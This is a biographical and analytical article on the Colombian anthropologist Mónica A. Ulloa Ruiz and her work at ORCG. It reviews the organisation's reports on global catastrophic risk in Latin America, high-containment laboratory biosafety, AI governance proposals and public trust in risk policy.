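# Mónica A. Ulloa Ruiz: career and research on global catastrophic risk and AI governance

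## Education, posts and the move into AI governance

Mónica A. Ulloa Ruiz is a Colombian anthropologist who works on policy for global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, severe pandemics and the misuse or failure of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Ulloa trained in the social studies of science, which examines how people make scientific knowledge, expertise and technology, and how a society comes to trust them. From 2023 Ulloa worked at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a small organisation that takes research on these risks to governments in the Spanish-speaking world. In 2025 Ulloa moved from global catastrophic risks in general to AI. Ulloa's publications are mainly team reports on catastrophic risk in Latin America, an article with Joaquín Montes on how communities perceive risk, and an article with Guillem Bas on AI as a national security issue in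 the United States.

### Global catastrophic risk and ORCG

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a possible event that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide. This definition closely follows ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks*, a set of infographics that gives a major volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a nuclear war as examples. Academic definitions are stricter. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz (2024), in *Desastres locales a soluciones globales*, credit the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 classified risks by scope and severity. They describe a GCR as one that affects most of humanity, lowers human well-being for a long time and could kill a tenth or more of the world's population. Their list runs from asteroid impacts to gradual totalitarianism and allows for risks not yet identified. ORCG's looser definition suits an organisation that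 deals with disaster agencies, since a ministry can plan for a failed harvest without first working out how many people would die worldwide.

ORCG says it began in February 2023, first under the name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. In ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, the staff describe it as a science-diplomacy organisation, meaning that they connect decision-makers with experts and write evidence-based publications. It covers Brazil and the 19 countries in Europe and the Americas where Spanish is the official and majority language, which together have about 680 million people. It initially focused mainly on biological risks, AI, and abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios, in which soot or ash from a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact blocks the sun and ruins harvests.

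Around the end of 2023, ORCG set out its method in a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an organisation's activities should lead to its goal. The staff first look for an opportunity to put a risk on an institution's political agenda. They then explain the risk to the officials concerned, many of whom have never encountered the idea of a GCR. Next, they try to get proposals into law, national disaster plans or similar strategies, and they follow up so that the documents lead to action. Finally, once a measure is established in one country, ORCG hopes that others will copy it. The team writes long reports to build its own knowledge of a subject, and uses shorter policy recommendations, workshops and infographics to present the findings to officials. It publishes academic articles partly to advance knowledge and partly, according to the plan, to raise the organisation's credibility.

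The case for a regional organisation is that generic recommendations can fail or even backfire when their authors do not know a country's institutions and resources, and that officials listen more readily to people they already trust. ORCG also argues that Latin America is neglected. Most groups that work on GCRs are in English-speaking countries and, to a lesser degree, in central and northern Europe, so another group in Latin America should find opportunities that nobody has taken. Its staff cite their first nine months, when they found so many opportunities that they expected many more. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the staff were counting opportunities they had identified themselves. They did have a definite early result, however, when an Argentine government commission on risk scenarios included their chapter on extreme food catastrophes in its working manual.

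### From anthropology to policy transfer

Ulloa has a bachelor's degree in anthropology and a master's in social studies of science, both from the Universidad Nacional de Colombia, according to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. When Riesgos Catastróficos Globales introduced its newly hired team in 2023, it described Ulloa as a specialist in the production and uses of technology with more than five years of experience in environmental and social impact studies. Ulloa's published biographies don't include the dates of the degrees, a thesis title or the names of earlier employers.

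In December 2022, two months before ORCG began, Ulloa opened an account on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. People in this movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. ORCG later presented much of its work on the forum, and most of the posts under Ulloa's name are signed by a whole team.

Ulloa's post at ORCG was in "policy transfer", which means bringing research findings or policies into the work of governments and other institutions. The 2023 team had two policy transfer officers, Ulloa and Daniela Tiznado, a Mexican food engineer. Ulloa's entry lists skills in handling qualitative data, mapping stakeholders (identifying the people and offices with a say in a matter), analysing how citizens perceive an issue, and building relations with public and private institutions. These skills closely fit the early steps of ORCG's method,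 which require finding out which office is responsible for a risk that no law mentions, who in that office might take it up, and how to present it to them. The entry gives her main interest as research on science and technology policy, and on how the transfer of knowledge can improve people's living conditions.

In practice, the job included a good deal of research. ORCG's theory of change cites its 2023 mapping of high-containment laboratories in Latin America, with Ulloa as first author. For the article on AI and security, Ulloa designed the method, processed the texts and drafted the results, while Bas contributed more to the theory and discussion. That article gives Ulloa's title as "Policy Transfer Lead", while the forum profile gives it as "Policy Transfer Professional". It is unclear whether "Lead" marks a promotion or is just another title for the same job.

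Six people appear repeatedly alongside Ulloa in ORCG's output. Jorge Torres Celis, a Colombian geologist with a master's degree from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, coordinated the team and its projects, and his name usually comes first on the forum posts. Roberto Tinoco, a Colombian lawyer who had spent 11 years in government posts in trade, foreign relations, security and defence, joined as "science diplomat". He had the most direct experience of any member with the officials ORCG wanted to reach. Claudette Salinas Leyva, a Mexican lawyer and a consultant at the United Nations Foundation, was an affiliate who studied how institutions in low- and middle-income countries can become more resilient.

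Guillem Bas Graells, a Spanish graduate in security and technology, started as an intern in policy transfer and diplomacy, where Ulloa also worked, and was the organisation's AI coordinator by 2025. Jaime Sevilla and Juan García were the first board of directors. Sevilla directed Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and García managed research at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supply after catastrophes. By 2024, according to ORCG, García had become its director.

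Ulloa took ORCG's subjects to three academic meetings in 2023. At CTS Ecuador (CTS is the Spanish abbreviation for science, technology and society), the topic was how to classify and analyse risks from AI. At a Colombian colloquium on the social studies of science and technology, Ulloa spoke on measuring and valuing disasters as a path to global resilience. The third meeting was an Oxford workshop, "Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies". Existential risks threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and pluralism here means opening their study to more disciplines and points of view. ORCG's summary of the year gives no title for an Oxford talk, so Ulloa may have gone only as a participant. The other two meetings were in Ulloa's own academic field, where an audience would know the sociology of disasters much better than the literature on catastrophic AI risk.

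The Ecuador talk also shows that Ulloa's job already included AI two years before the change of field. The Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team had published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* in June 2023, and Ulloa co-signed the forum post that presented it.

### ORCG's finances

The 2023 team began with enough money for three months, which it planned to spend on a report about food security in a nuclear winter. Work on pandemics and AI would have to wait for donations. During 2024 ORCG received support from Longview Philanthropy for its part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and a grant from Open Philanthropy for a project called the AI Risk Explorer. At the end of that year ORCG reported that it had money for its AI work through 2025, but that shortages could stop its work in other areas.

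ORCG's earlier appeal, *Don't let other global catastrophic risks fall behind*, warned that without donations, most of the projects the team wanted to carry out in 2025 on pandemics, food security and general risk management would very probably not go ahead. It gave cost estimates for six of them, which add up to between 280,000 and 435,000 in an unstated currency. The cheapest were a study of Mexican hospitals' response to COVID-19 and a report on pandemic preparedness under the North American trade agreement, at 25,000 to 40,000 each. The most expensive was a handbook to help governments apply the OECD's framework for emerging risks, at 100,000 to 150,000. The staff argued that the boom in funding for AI safety was welcome but risked overshadowing equally important dangers.

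Bas, Torres and García signed both of those texts. In about May 2025 a larger group, including Ulloa and Tinoco, signed an "Emergency call for ORCG support". About three months later Ulloa announced a move from catastrophic risk in general to AI. ORCG had money for its AI work but lacked it for its work on catastrophic risk in general. Ulloa does not mention funding in explaining the change, though the timing suggests the two may be connected.

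### The change of field in 2025

Ulloa's explanation focuses more on how someone with that background could be useful in AI than on why AI matters. Ulloa already had some experience of AI regulation but doubted that it was the best area to contribute to, given the skills and knowledge acquired so far. Ulloa decided to test writing instead, as a skill that offered a comparative advantage, at least in Spanish. Ulloa could make a career of it by running communications for an organisation concerned with AI, reporting on global debates for readers in the region, or starting an independent project on neglected topics and gradually building an audience.

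To test the idea, Ulloa went to EAG London, an effective altruism conference, and talked with more than twenty people from different fields. The conversations weakened the case for writing as an occupation in itself. Good prose is not enough in a crowded niche, especially in a second language. Journalism in English also requires strong networks, quick turnaround and a tolerance for public exposure, none of which Ulloa considered personal strengths. Several people made the more encouraging point that a text with few readers can still have considerable influence if it reaches the right ones at the right moment. That requires solid research, knowledge of the field and a clear idea of who should receive the message. Ulloa also came away convinced that writers should involve their intended readers during the research, so that the readers' reactions can shape it.

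Much of this would have been familiar to Ulloa from policy transfer. ORCG's method had depended on knowing the other party's interests and on building trust before making a proposal. The method she took from London was nearly the same, but it used essays instead of reports and dealt only with AI.

As a practical test, Ulloa next published once a week for a month on Aixo, the Substack newsletter of an organisation Ulloa described as new. Ulloa alternated short comments on a recent article or news item with longer essays that needed more research. A short post took two or three hours and a long one up to twice that. Writing the essays had an unexpected benefit. It forced Ulloa to connect ideas and notice gaps in a debate, which improved the thinking before anybody had read the result. The news comments, by contrast, added little to an already saturated market.

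Ulloa concluded from this that research and analysis were the main strength and that writing should serve them, making the work more valuable by letting other people understand, check and reuse it. Ulloa planned to keep posting, using each post to test an idea that might grow into a report, a policy recommendation or an academic paper. Ulloa would ask colleagues, and sometimes officials or technical experts, for early comments, and would favor perspectives that AI governance had neglected. Ulloa claimed some authority on one of these, the overlap between managing the risks of advanced AI and helping societies withstand and adapt to it.

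A month of weekly posts is a very small trial. Ulloa reported hours spent and impressions formed, but gave no readership figures or examples of a post changing an official's mind, and offered to share such results later if people were interested. The observation about essays and clear thinking can be supported without an audience, but the hope that a well-aimed post can influence policy cannot. At that point, this hope rested on what people at the conference had told Ulloa.

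### Position in 2026

Ulloa wrote of working with the organisation behind Aixo but did not give a job title or explain who runs the organisation, who funds it or what it does besides the newsletter. Ulloa also did not announce a departure from ORCG, and the article with Bas, which the two revised in June 2025, still lists ORCG as their employer.

The most recent dated evidence also supports this, but only weakly. In June 2026 Ulloa's forum profile still gave the job title "Policy Transfer Professional" at ORCG. The profile had shown the same title about five months earlier, along with the same 16 posts and the same "karma" score of 534, the forum's tally of readers' votes. With so little activity on the account, the job title may be out of date. Ulloa may have left ORCG in 2025 without updating the profile, or may have kept a post there alongside the work for Aixo.

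ORCG itself appears to have survived its funding crisis. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey of the region's organisations by a Brazilian researcher, includes ORCG's Spanish-language work on GCRs among current efforts. This is some evidence that ORCG is still active, because the survey separates active projects from defunct ones and reports that two of the region's best-known training programmes had closed. However, it mentions no recent ORCG publication, and it places the organisation in Spain, whereas Ulloa and Bas gave its address in 2025 as Baltimore, in the United States.

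## The ORCG reports on catastrophic risk in Latin America

Most Latin American governments already have offices, committees and laws for dealing with earthquakes, floods and storms. Argentina created its national risk management system, SINAGIR, in 2016, and Chile passed its first general law on the subject in 2021. Ulloa co-signed ORCG reports that asked these existing offices to add a few rare, worldwide risks to the hazards they already plan for. The officials who deal with drought, for example, would also have a plan for a year with too little sunlight to grow wheat.

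### Why national plans leave these risks out

A national risk register is a government's list of the dangers it should prepare for, usually with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Floods are easy to include because they happen often enough for officials to estimate their frequency and cost, they affect a known area, and the rest of the country can send help. A global catastrophe may have no precedent in living memory, may start on another continent, and would strike many countries at once, leaving few able to help the others.

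Officials who build a register from past events will therefore fill it with common disasters. ORCG cites a United Nations finding that "extensive" risk, meaning frequent and mostly small disasters, accounted for 99.7% of the events recorded in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1990 and 2013. Floods make up 60% of recorded events in Argentina's latest national plan, according to El Cronista's *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026).

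In *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, the ORCG team blames three biases among planners, who concentrate on threats that their country often faces, that arise inside its borders, or that could arrive soon. The length of the planning period alone can change how threats rank. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance of happening during a five-year plan, but about a 40% chance over fifty years.

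The national plans the team reviewed fit this explanation. Only Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics, and only briefly. The five countries that lead a regional index of AI governance all left AI out of their disaster plans. No country had a specific plan for feeding people in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS). Governments sometimes added a new danger, but often after it had struck. Costa Rica drew up an emergency plan for cyberattacks after an attack on thirty public institutions in 2022, and the plans of Panama and Uruguay date from after the start of COVID-19. Planning after the first disaster can work for cyberattacks, but a country may not recover from its first nuclear winter.

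The team also argues that prevention saves money, citing an estimate that each dollar spent on it saves four to seven dollars in disaster response. That estimate covers disasters in general, so it doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend on nuclear winter. COVID-19 is a better argument, because it killed about 100 times as many people as all natural disasters kill in a year, according to another figure the team cites.

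ORCG recommends the broader registers of the United Kingdom, New Zealand and several northern European countries as models, but these have gaps too. The 2023 British register includes a nuclear war started by miscalculation, yet the team found no British plan for the effects of a nuclear winter on farming.

### The laboratory mapping

*Biosafety in BSL-3, BSL-3+ and BSL-4 Laboratories* (Ulloa, Torres and Tinoco, 2023) addresses a more specific danger, the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. BSL-3 (biosafety level 3) laboratories handle microbes that can spread through the air and cause life-threatening infections, but for which treatments exist. BSL-4 laboratories handle lethal microbes with no known vaccine or treatment. BSL-3+ is an informal grade between the two, for riskier work such as research on highly pathogenic bird flu. It has no international definition, and little research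 shows that its extra precautions make the work safer.

The mapping is a desk study that started from the Global Biolabs report by King's College London, the only central inventory, and compared it with government documents and other sources for each country. In early 2023 King's counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, ten more than in 2021. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The only one in South America was a planned laboratory in Brazil. King's also found 57 laboratories that described themselves as BSL-3+, four of them in Brazil and Argentina. Ulloa, Torres and Tinoco added two BSL-4 laboratories and one BSL-3+ laboratory missing from the inventory.

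| Country | BSL-4 | BSL-3+ | BSL-3 | Rules for laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1, added by the team | Shares 4 with Brazil | Yes, no total | Scattered manuals and sector rules; no official list of laboratories found |
| Brazil | 1 planned; 1 for foot-and-mouth disease, added by the team | Shares 4 with Argentina, including 1 planned | Yes, no total | Divided between ministries, with gaps for universities |
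| Mexico | None found | 1, added by the team | Yes, no total | 32 official standards; unclear who supervises |
| Colombia | None found | None found | Yes, no total | Seven laws and national guidelines from 2022 |
| Chile | None found | None found | Yes, no total | Guide for clinical laboratories; no consolidated registry |
| Panama | None found | None found | Yes, no total | No detailed official rules found |
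| Peru | None found | None found | Yes, no total | Not covered |

The two extra BSL-4 laboratories are the most striking result and also the most doubtful. The Brazilian one works on foot-and-mouth disease, which seriously threatens cattle but rarely infects people. The Argentine one appears to belong to Senasa, the national animal and plant health agency. Officials may have graded both by the danger to livestock, in which case the laboratories would not fit the article's definition of BSL-4. The team does not discuss this possibility, and in the later Latin America report ORCG states without qualification that countries like Brazil and Argentina have BSL-4 laboratories.

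The lack of totals for BSL-3 laboratories is a larger gap, since they are far more common. Ulloa, Torres and Tinoco acknowledge that their sources often conflict and that the region may have unlisted laboratories. Their review of the rules is also uneven. They report that university laboratories in Brazil had no designated supervisor unless they worked with genetically modified organisms, and that there was no regular, compulsory system for reporting accidents. Their source is a 2011 volume by the US National Academy of Sciences, so the rules may have changed by 2023. Colombia did best, with centralised rules that were easy to access.

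The article ends with eight recommendations. The main one is for each country's health ministry to write a single set of rules with biosafety experts and laboratories, and to review it about every three to five years. Each laboratory would have its own risk management team, and qualified biosafety professionals would supervise and audit it. Laboratories would have to tell the authorities when they design, build or open a facility, and health ministries would use this information to publish a regional map. The team also wants a database of experts, an online tool for checking whether research could be misused, and regular exchanges of good practice.

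The remaining recommendation is a system for reporting accidents without punishment. Staff who fear for their jobs will hide mistakes, but a promise of no punishment could also protect people who broke the rules. The team proposes anonymous reports reviewed by an independent committee, but does not specify when misconduct should still lead to a penalty. It is more careful about the map, and wants officials to consider how someone could misuse the information before publishing it.

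In 2024 ORCG surveyed professionals in nine countries about biosafety. Their top priorities were training programmes and stronger regulation, which gives some support to the earlier call for better rules.

### The Latin America report

*Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* covers Brazil and 18 Spanish-speaking countries. The team reviewed national disaster plans and interviewed disaster officials, staff of international bodies, academics and people from organisations that work on GCRs. The people from these organisations had a stake in the conclusion. The director of the Global Challenges Foundation, for instance, was interviewed, so the foundation's promotion of the report on its website, in *Transforming risk management*, is not an independent endorsement.

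The report has six general proposals:

- **Risk assessment.** Governments should include GCRs in their national risk assessments, using a common method that the UN's regional disaster office could coordinate. Officials would review the assumptions behind their results, such as the time horizon and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one.
- **Priorities.** Planners should give weight to unlikely disasters with very large effects. They should also prepare for problems that several hazards have in common, such as broken supply chains.
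- **Institutions.** Each ministry would manage the catastrophic risks in its own field, and the national risk office would oversee the ministries. An independent commission inside that office would carry out audits, though it is not obvious how independent it could be there.
- **Finance.** Governments should spend more before disasters happen, set up a catastrophe insurance programme and contribute to an international fund for preparation.
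- **Cooperation.** Countries should extend their joint arrangements for geological and environmental disasters to GCRs.
- **Communication.** Experts should explain GCRs in plain language, with pandemics as the familiar example and a six-colour scale to show how serious each risk is.

On AI, the team first recommends that every country adopt a national strategy or plan and pass legislation, both addressing the technology's risks. One public body would be responsible for AI, and its risk assessments would feed into the national disaster management process. This would put AI in the same register as earthquakes, which connects the AI recommendations to the rest of the report. Any training of AI models in the region would have to meet strict security and reliability standards.

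The second proposal is to monitor how people use AI, starting with public services and critical infrastructure. If a health service used AI to shorten waiting lists, officials would keep checking that the AI did not discriminate between patients. If an electricity grid used AI, they would check that the system could withstand cyberattacks and unexpected conditions. Inspectors would also examine commercial products and could order a company to fix or withdraw a dangerous one. Governments would track the effects of automation on unemployment and inequality.

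Finally, the team wants Latin American countries to help write international AI rules by taking an active part in negotiations at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20.

These proposals suit a region that mostly buys its AI from abroad, but they do little about the report's worst scenarios. A national inspector can keep a product off the local market but cannot control how a company in California trains its next model. If advanced systems cause a catastrophe by themselves, as the team fears they might, it will probably originate with such a company. International rules could apply to that company, but the team gives no example of Latin American countries securing a binding rule on AI. Its best precedent is the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The precedent most closely related to AI is a joint call in 2023 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

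### A reader's objections and the 2024 edition

A reader on the EA Forum criticized the report in a comment on its announcement. The reader thought ORCG's definition of a GCR was broad enough to include the 2008 financial crisis, and questioned why the team had left out war and extreme global warming. The reader also found the choice of historical examples odd, because the team cites the Tambora eruption of 1815, which by the reader's figures killed no more than 250,000 people, but not the El Niño event of 1876–79, which killed 30 to 50 million.

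The report focuses on AI, biological risks and ASRS on the grounds that scientists and politicians have generally neglected them. This is a fair reason to leave out global warming, which already has its own treaties and research programmes, but it is less convincing for war. The team discusses nuclear war mainly as a cause of lost sunlight and failed harvests, and does not explain why other effects of a major war deserve less attention.

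The reader also asked what catastrophe insurance would cover. In the Spanish version, *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales*, the ORCG team complains that existing programmes have failed to cover 60% of past losses from natural catastrophes and 99% of those from outbreaks of infectious disease. The reader replied that if the team meant local disasters, more insurance would help but could also encourage people to stay in dangerous places. If the team meant GCRs, the reader argued, no existing insurance system could survive the loss.

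The full proposal addresses only part of this. Premiums would rise with a customer's exposure to hazards, so people living on a flood plain would pay more. But the team also wants the programme to cover threats to most of humanity, with the state guaranteeing losses above a certain limit. Insurance works because only some customers need a payout at the same time. In a global catastrophe, nearly all of them would need one, the state would also be short of money, and payouts would not help if there were no food to buy. The proposed international fund makes more sense because governments would spend the money on preparing for a catastrophe.

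The reader also objected that Brazil and Mexico, which have more than half of the region's people, barely appear in the report. The complaint is justified for Brazil, the region's largest country, which is not among the 15 countries in the report's table of national disaster plans. The reader also wanted a newer source for the annual cost of disasters, which the team had taken from a 2002 publication. The English version has the same figure and the same broad definition of a GCR.

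The team did not reply publicly on the forum, where the list of posts by Bas shows only one comment under the announcement. It may have answered by email. Later in 2024 ORCG published an edition it called "updated", but the only change it described was a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, and it mentioned no revisions in response to the criticism.

### The reports on Argentina, Spain and Guatemala

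ORCG's *Seguridad Alimentaria en Argentina en caso de ERALS* (2023) considers how Argentina could feed itself in an ASRS. It recommends plans for the water supply, subsidies to keep farmers planting, and agreements to maintain trade in essential supplies. Southern South America might still have relatively good conditions for growing food, so preparations there could also help other countries.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain*, also from 2023, addressed the team's work on AI to a European government. That year ORCG published proposals for Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. In 2024 ORCG named Spain's AI supervision agency among its contacts but reported no change in Spanish policy.

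ORCG's *Propuestas para la prevención y detección de enfermedades infecciosas emergentes en Guatemala* (2023) deals with new diseases, especially those that pass from animals to people. The team proposed joint training for doctors and vets, a shared surveillance system, and a way for local communities to report possible outbreaks by mobile phone. It also called for stronger action against wildlife trafficking and deforestation, which bring people into contact with new pathogens.

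### Who signed the reports

| Work | Named authors |
|---|---|
| Laboratory mapping | Ulloa, Torres, Tinoco |
| Latin America report | Salinas, Ulloa, Bas, Tinoco, Torres, Sevilla, García |
| Argentina strategic proposal | Torres, Ulloa, Tiznado, Tinoco, Bas, Sevilla, García, Morgan, Denkenberger |
| Guatemala report | Ulloa, Bas, Tinoco, Torres, Salinas, Bruno Hernández, Flores, Paiz |
| Systematic review of AI risk taxonomies | Bas, Tinoco, Salinas, Sevilla |

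Ulloa is listed first on the laboratory and Guatemala studies. ORCG states that Salinas, Ulloa and Bas contributed equally to the Latin America report. The forum announcement gives the names in a different order and appears under Torres's name in Roberto Tinoco's list of posts, so forum bylines are a poor guide to who did most of the work. The evidence of Ulloa's involvement in the Spanish report is the co-signed forum post.

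The systematic review, a study of 36 earlier works on AI risk, has four named authors. Ulloa is not one of them, but gave a talk on the same subject in Ecuador in 2023. In 2024 ORCG also published *Progress in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* and *On the global importance of Latin America in AI governance*. It lists no authors for either, so there is no basis for crediting them to Ulloa.

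### Effect on policy

Most of the outside evidence concerns publicity. ORCG says the new edition of the Latin America report attracted considerable press attention, including an article in the newspaper El Heraldo. The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture lists the laboratory mapping, *Biosafety in BSL-3, BSL-3+ and BSL-4 laboratories*, in its online policy library. This shows that a regional institution noticed the work, but it doesn't show that any government changed its rules.

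The best evidence of an effect on policy comes from Argentina. In June 2023 Silvia La Ruffa, then executive secretary of SINAGIR, wrote a foreword to the food security report, saying she hoped the report's recommendations would contribute to the national disaster plan for 2024–2030. Although ORCG published the foreword, it is good evidence that a senior official took the work seriously. ORCG is the only source for the claim that a government commission included the team's ASRS chapter in its working manual, and the claim is hard for outsiders to check because ORCG describes the chapter as an internal government document.

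A working manual must also go through several steps before it becomes an approved plan. Argentina eventually adopted a plan for 2025–2029, which the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional (2026) approved that April in *Resolución 334/2026*. In the introduction to the Government of Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres* (2026), officials write that more than seventy participants contributed to the technical drafting, but they do not name ORCG there. They add that SINAGIR's executive secretariat later revised the plan to fit the government's restructuring of the state and merged some of the commissions' topics. They do not make clear whether the chapter survived these changes.

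ORCG apparently still had work to do after the chapter reached the commission. At the end of 2024, it listed a workshop in which participants rehearsed a response to an ASRS in Argentina, and it said it was still trying to get its ASRS recommendations into the plans of several South American governments.

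## How public perception of risk shapes policy

ORCG wrote its reports mainly for officials. In *Desastres locales a soluciones globales*, published in the Colombian journal *Analecta Política* in 2024, Montes and Ulloa Ruiz consider the public. They argue that a policy on global catastrophic risks can fail, even if the science behind it is sound, when people distrust the institutions responsible for it.

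After the earthquakes at Northridge in 1994 and Kobe in 1995, engineers increasingly designed buildings for the strongest earthquake they could predict, because the possible losses far exceeded the extra cost of construction. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz begin with this example, and they think the same comparison justifies spending on GCRs. Governments still spend little on these risks. Familiar explanations include uncertain probabilities and competing needs, and Montes and Ulloa Ruiz add a social one.

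### The social perception of risk

The social perception of risk is the way communities judge and respond to a risk, as shaped by their culture, history and trust in institutions. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz distinguish it from two approaches that start with the individual. In the axiomatic approach, researchers study how people turn objective information, such as a probability of death, into a conclusion about what the risk means for their own lives. In the psychometric approach, researchers use cognitive psychology to study the emotions and mental shortcuts that make some dangers seem worse than others.

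Earlier work on GCRs had also dealt with cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement. Distinguishing these errors from reasonable distrust matters for policy. Someone who ignores pandemics because none has happened recently is making a mistake that better information might correct. But a fishing village that doubts a ministry's safety figures because the ministry has misled it before may be reasoning well, and more figures from the same ministry will not help much.

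Montes and Ulloa Ruiz take this view of trust from two sociologists. Ulrich Beck described a "risk society", in which people spend much of their effort coping with dangers created by modern science and technology. People once believed that scientific institutions could control these dangers, but nuclear and environmental risks weakened that belief, and the institutions lost authority. Brian Wynne argued that lay people judge experts by how reliable the responsible institutions have been. He saw this judgment as more than a feeling, because the quality of an institution's control is part of the physical risk. For example, a nuclear plant is more dangerous if it is badly run.

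### The argument and its method

The argument has four steps:

1. Communities judge a risk partly by whether they trust the institutions in charge of it.
2. Their judgements affect which policies governments adopt and whether people obey them.
3. Governments will probably manage GCRs through the institutions that already manage local risks.
4. People who design GCR policy therefore need to study public perception, and cannot work only from the top down.

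ORCG relied on the same expectation about institutions when it asked governments to add global catastrophic risks to their national risk registers. If that expectation is right, the public's trust or distrust of a health ministry after its past vaccination campaigns will carry over to a new plan for a severe pandemic.

The conclusion is strongest for measures that need millions of people to cooperate, such as vaccination or food rationing, or that need a town's consent, such as building a laboratory. It is weaker for measures that require almost nothing from the public. For example, astronomers can track dangerous asteroids whether or not people trust them, although they still need government funding for telescopes.

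Montes and Ulloa Ruiz say they carried out a systematic review. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for peer-reviewed articles in English or Spanish that dealt directly with the social perception of risk and its management. But they don't report how many articles they found, how many they kept or what the ones they kept showed as a group. Readers therefore can't check the selection, and being able to do so is the main advantage of a systematic review over an ordinary one.

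Most of the evidence comes from three cases, one local, one national and one global. The authors chose each because it illustrates the influence of perception. The cases help explain the idea, but they are a poor test of it because the authors did not look for cases in which a distrusted government succeeded or a trusted one failed.

### Radiation on the Isle of Man

The local case relies on a 1996 ethnographic study by R. McKechnie. People on the Isle of Man, in the Irish Sea, worried about radioactive discharges from the Sellafield reprocessing plant and fallout from the Chernobyl accident. Most of them did not work in the nuclear industry, and contamination threatened the farming and fishing they depended on.

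Experts and officials gave the danger less weight and had trouble explaining why. They often lacked specialised knowledge of the island, and the islanders distrusted outside bodies such as Sellafield and the British government. Farmers and fishermen were especially influential because other islanders saw them as representing the "real" life of the place, while scientific advice seemed foreign. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz use the case to show that experts need more than technical knowledge to have authority.

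They later conclude that policy on the island was ineffective as well as controversial, but they do not name a policy that failed or give any radiation measurements. This makes it hard to know whether the islanders had noticed a danger that the experts underestimated, or whether distrust had led them to exaggerate a small one. They also call the public's view of outside information biased, which is hard to reconcile with Wynne's defence of lay judgement.

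### Germany's exit from nuclear power

In the national case, European governments saw nuclear power as a way to avoid depending on foreign oil, but many German citizens came to see the plants themselves as the danger. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz date the governments' view to the 1950s and name OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, as the concern, although OPEC was not founded until 1960.

The turning point was a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl in the 1970s. The authorities ignored mass opposition, then responded to the protests with violence and falsely blamed radical left-wing groups, even though the region mostly voted conservative. Protesters also had older reasons for distrust, including the memory of the Nazi state and the fear of nuclear war. The movement grew over the following decades, and Germany closed its last three nuclear plants in April 2023.

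Meanwhile Germany had become the world's largest buyer of Russian energy, and Montes and Ulloa Ruiz argue that this gave Russia influence it counted on when it invaded Ukraine. In their view, the state's handling of the protests destroyed the trust it would have needed to discuss both risks openly. They describe one better way of handling the conflict, used by some courts, in which groups of experts debated technical questions and answered the judge. The questions came from citizens' concerns, and the experts helped to settle them.

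The best support for the argument comes from comparing Germany with France. The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl posed similar risks in both countries but changed public opinion much more in Germany. Physical danger alone cannot explain the difference, but national history might.

The link to Russian gas is less well supported. Germany used most of its gas for heating and industry, so keeping the nuclear plants would have replaced only part of it. The case also complicates the call to listen to the public, because the protesters eventually got what they wanted and, according to the article itself, the country became more exposed to another danger. A government that studies perception still has to decide what to do when the public fears the smaller of two risks, and the article offers no rule for that.

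### COVID-19 and the cost of a catastrophe

Montes and Ulloa Ruiz treat COVID-19 as the closest recent event to a GCR, and use its economic cost to test whether it qualifies. A conservative estimate put the losses at 10 trillion dollars by 2021, the figure Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had used as a threshold for a GCR in 2008. But adjusting for inflation would raise that threshold to about 14 trillion dollars, and Bostrom and Ćirković did not say over how many years to count the losses. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz conclude that whether COVID-19 was a GCR is open to debate.

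COVID-19 does not reach the adjusted figure unless later losses make up the difference. It also falls far short of the article's other threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, which would now mean about 800 million people. Another weakness of the cost test is that a disaster in rich countries causes more damage in dollars than an equally deadly one in poor countries.

Montes and Ulloa Ruiz draw their main evidence that public trust can matter more than official capacity from the COVID-19 pandemic. They compare countries' results with their scores on the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *Health system resilience and pandemic response* reports that the United States ranked first in the first edition, from October 2019, with 83.5 points, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The following year the United States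 had 25% of the world's recorded cases with 4% of its population. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz criticize the index for measuring institutions but largely leaving out the public. For example, its makers asked whether a health ministry could broadcast instructions but could not tell whether people would follow them.

They make a similar point about vaccines. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Germany bought many doses early, yet by March 2023 their vaccination rates were lower than those of Colombia, Peru, Brazil, Argentina and Chile. The authors suggest this was because Latin Americans had lived through earlier epidemics and already trusted their vaccination programmes. They find a similar effect in China, where memories of SARS led officials to react faster to the new virus, though not fast enough to contain it.

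The evidence for the role of trust is weaker than these examples suggest. The authors claim that refusal of COVID-19 vaccines depended on trust in institutions, but the study they cite is about Brazilian attitudes to science and dates from 2013, seven years before the vaccines existed.

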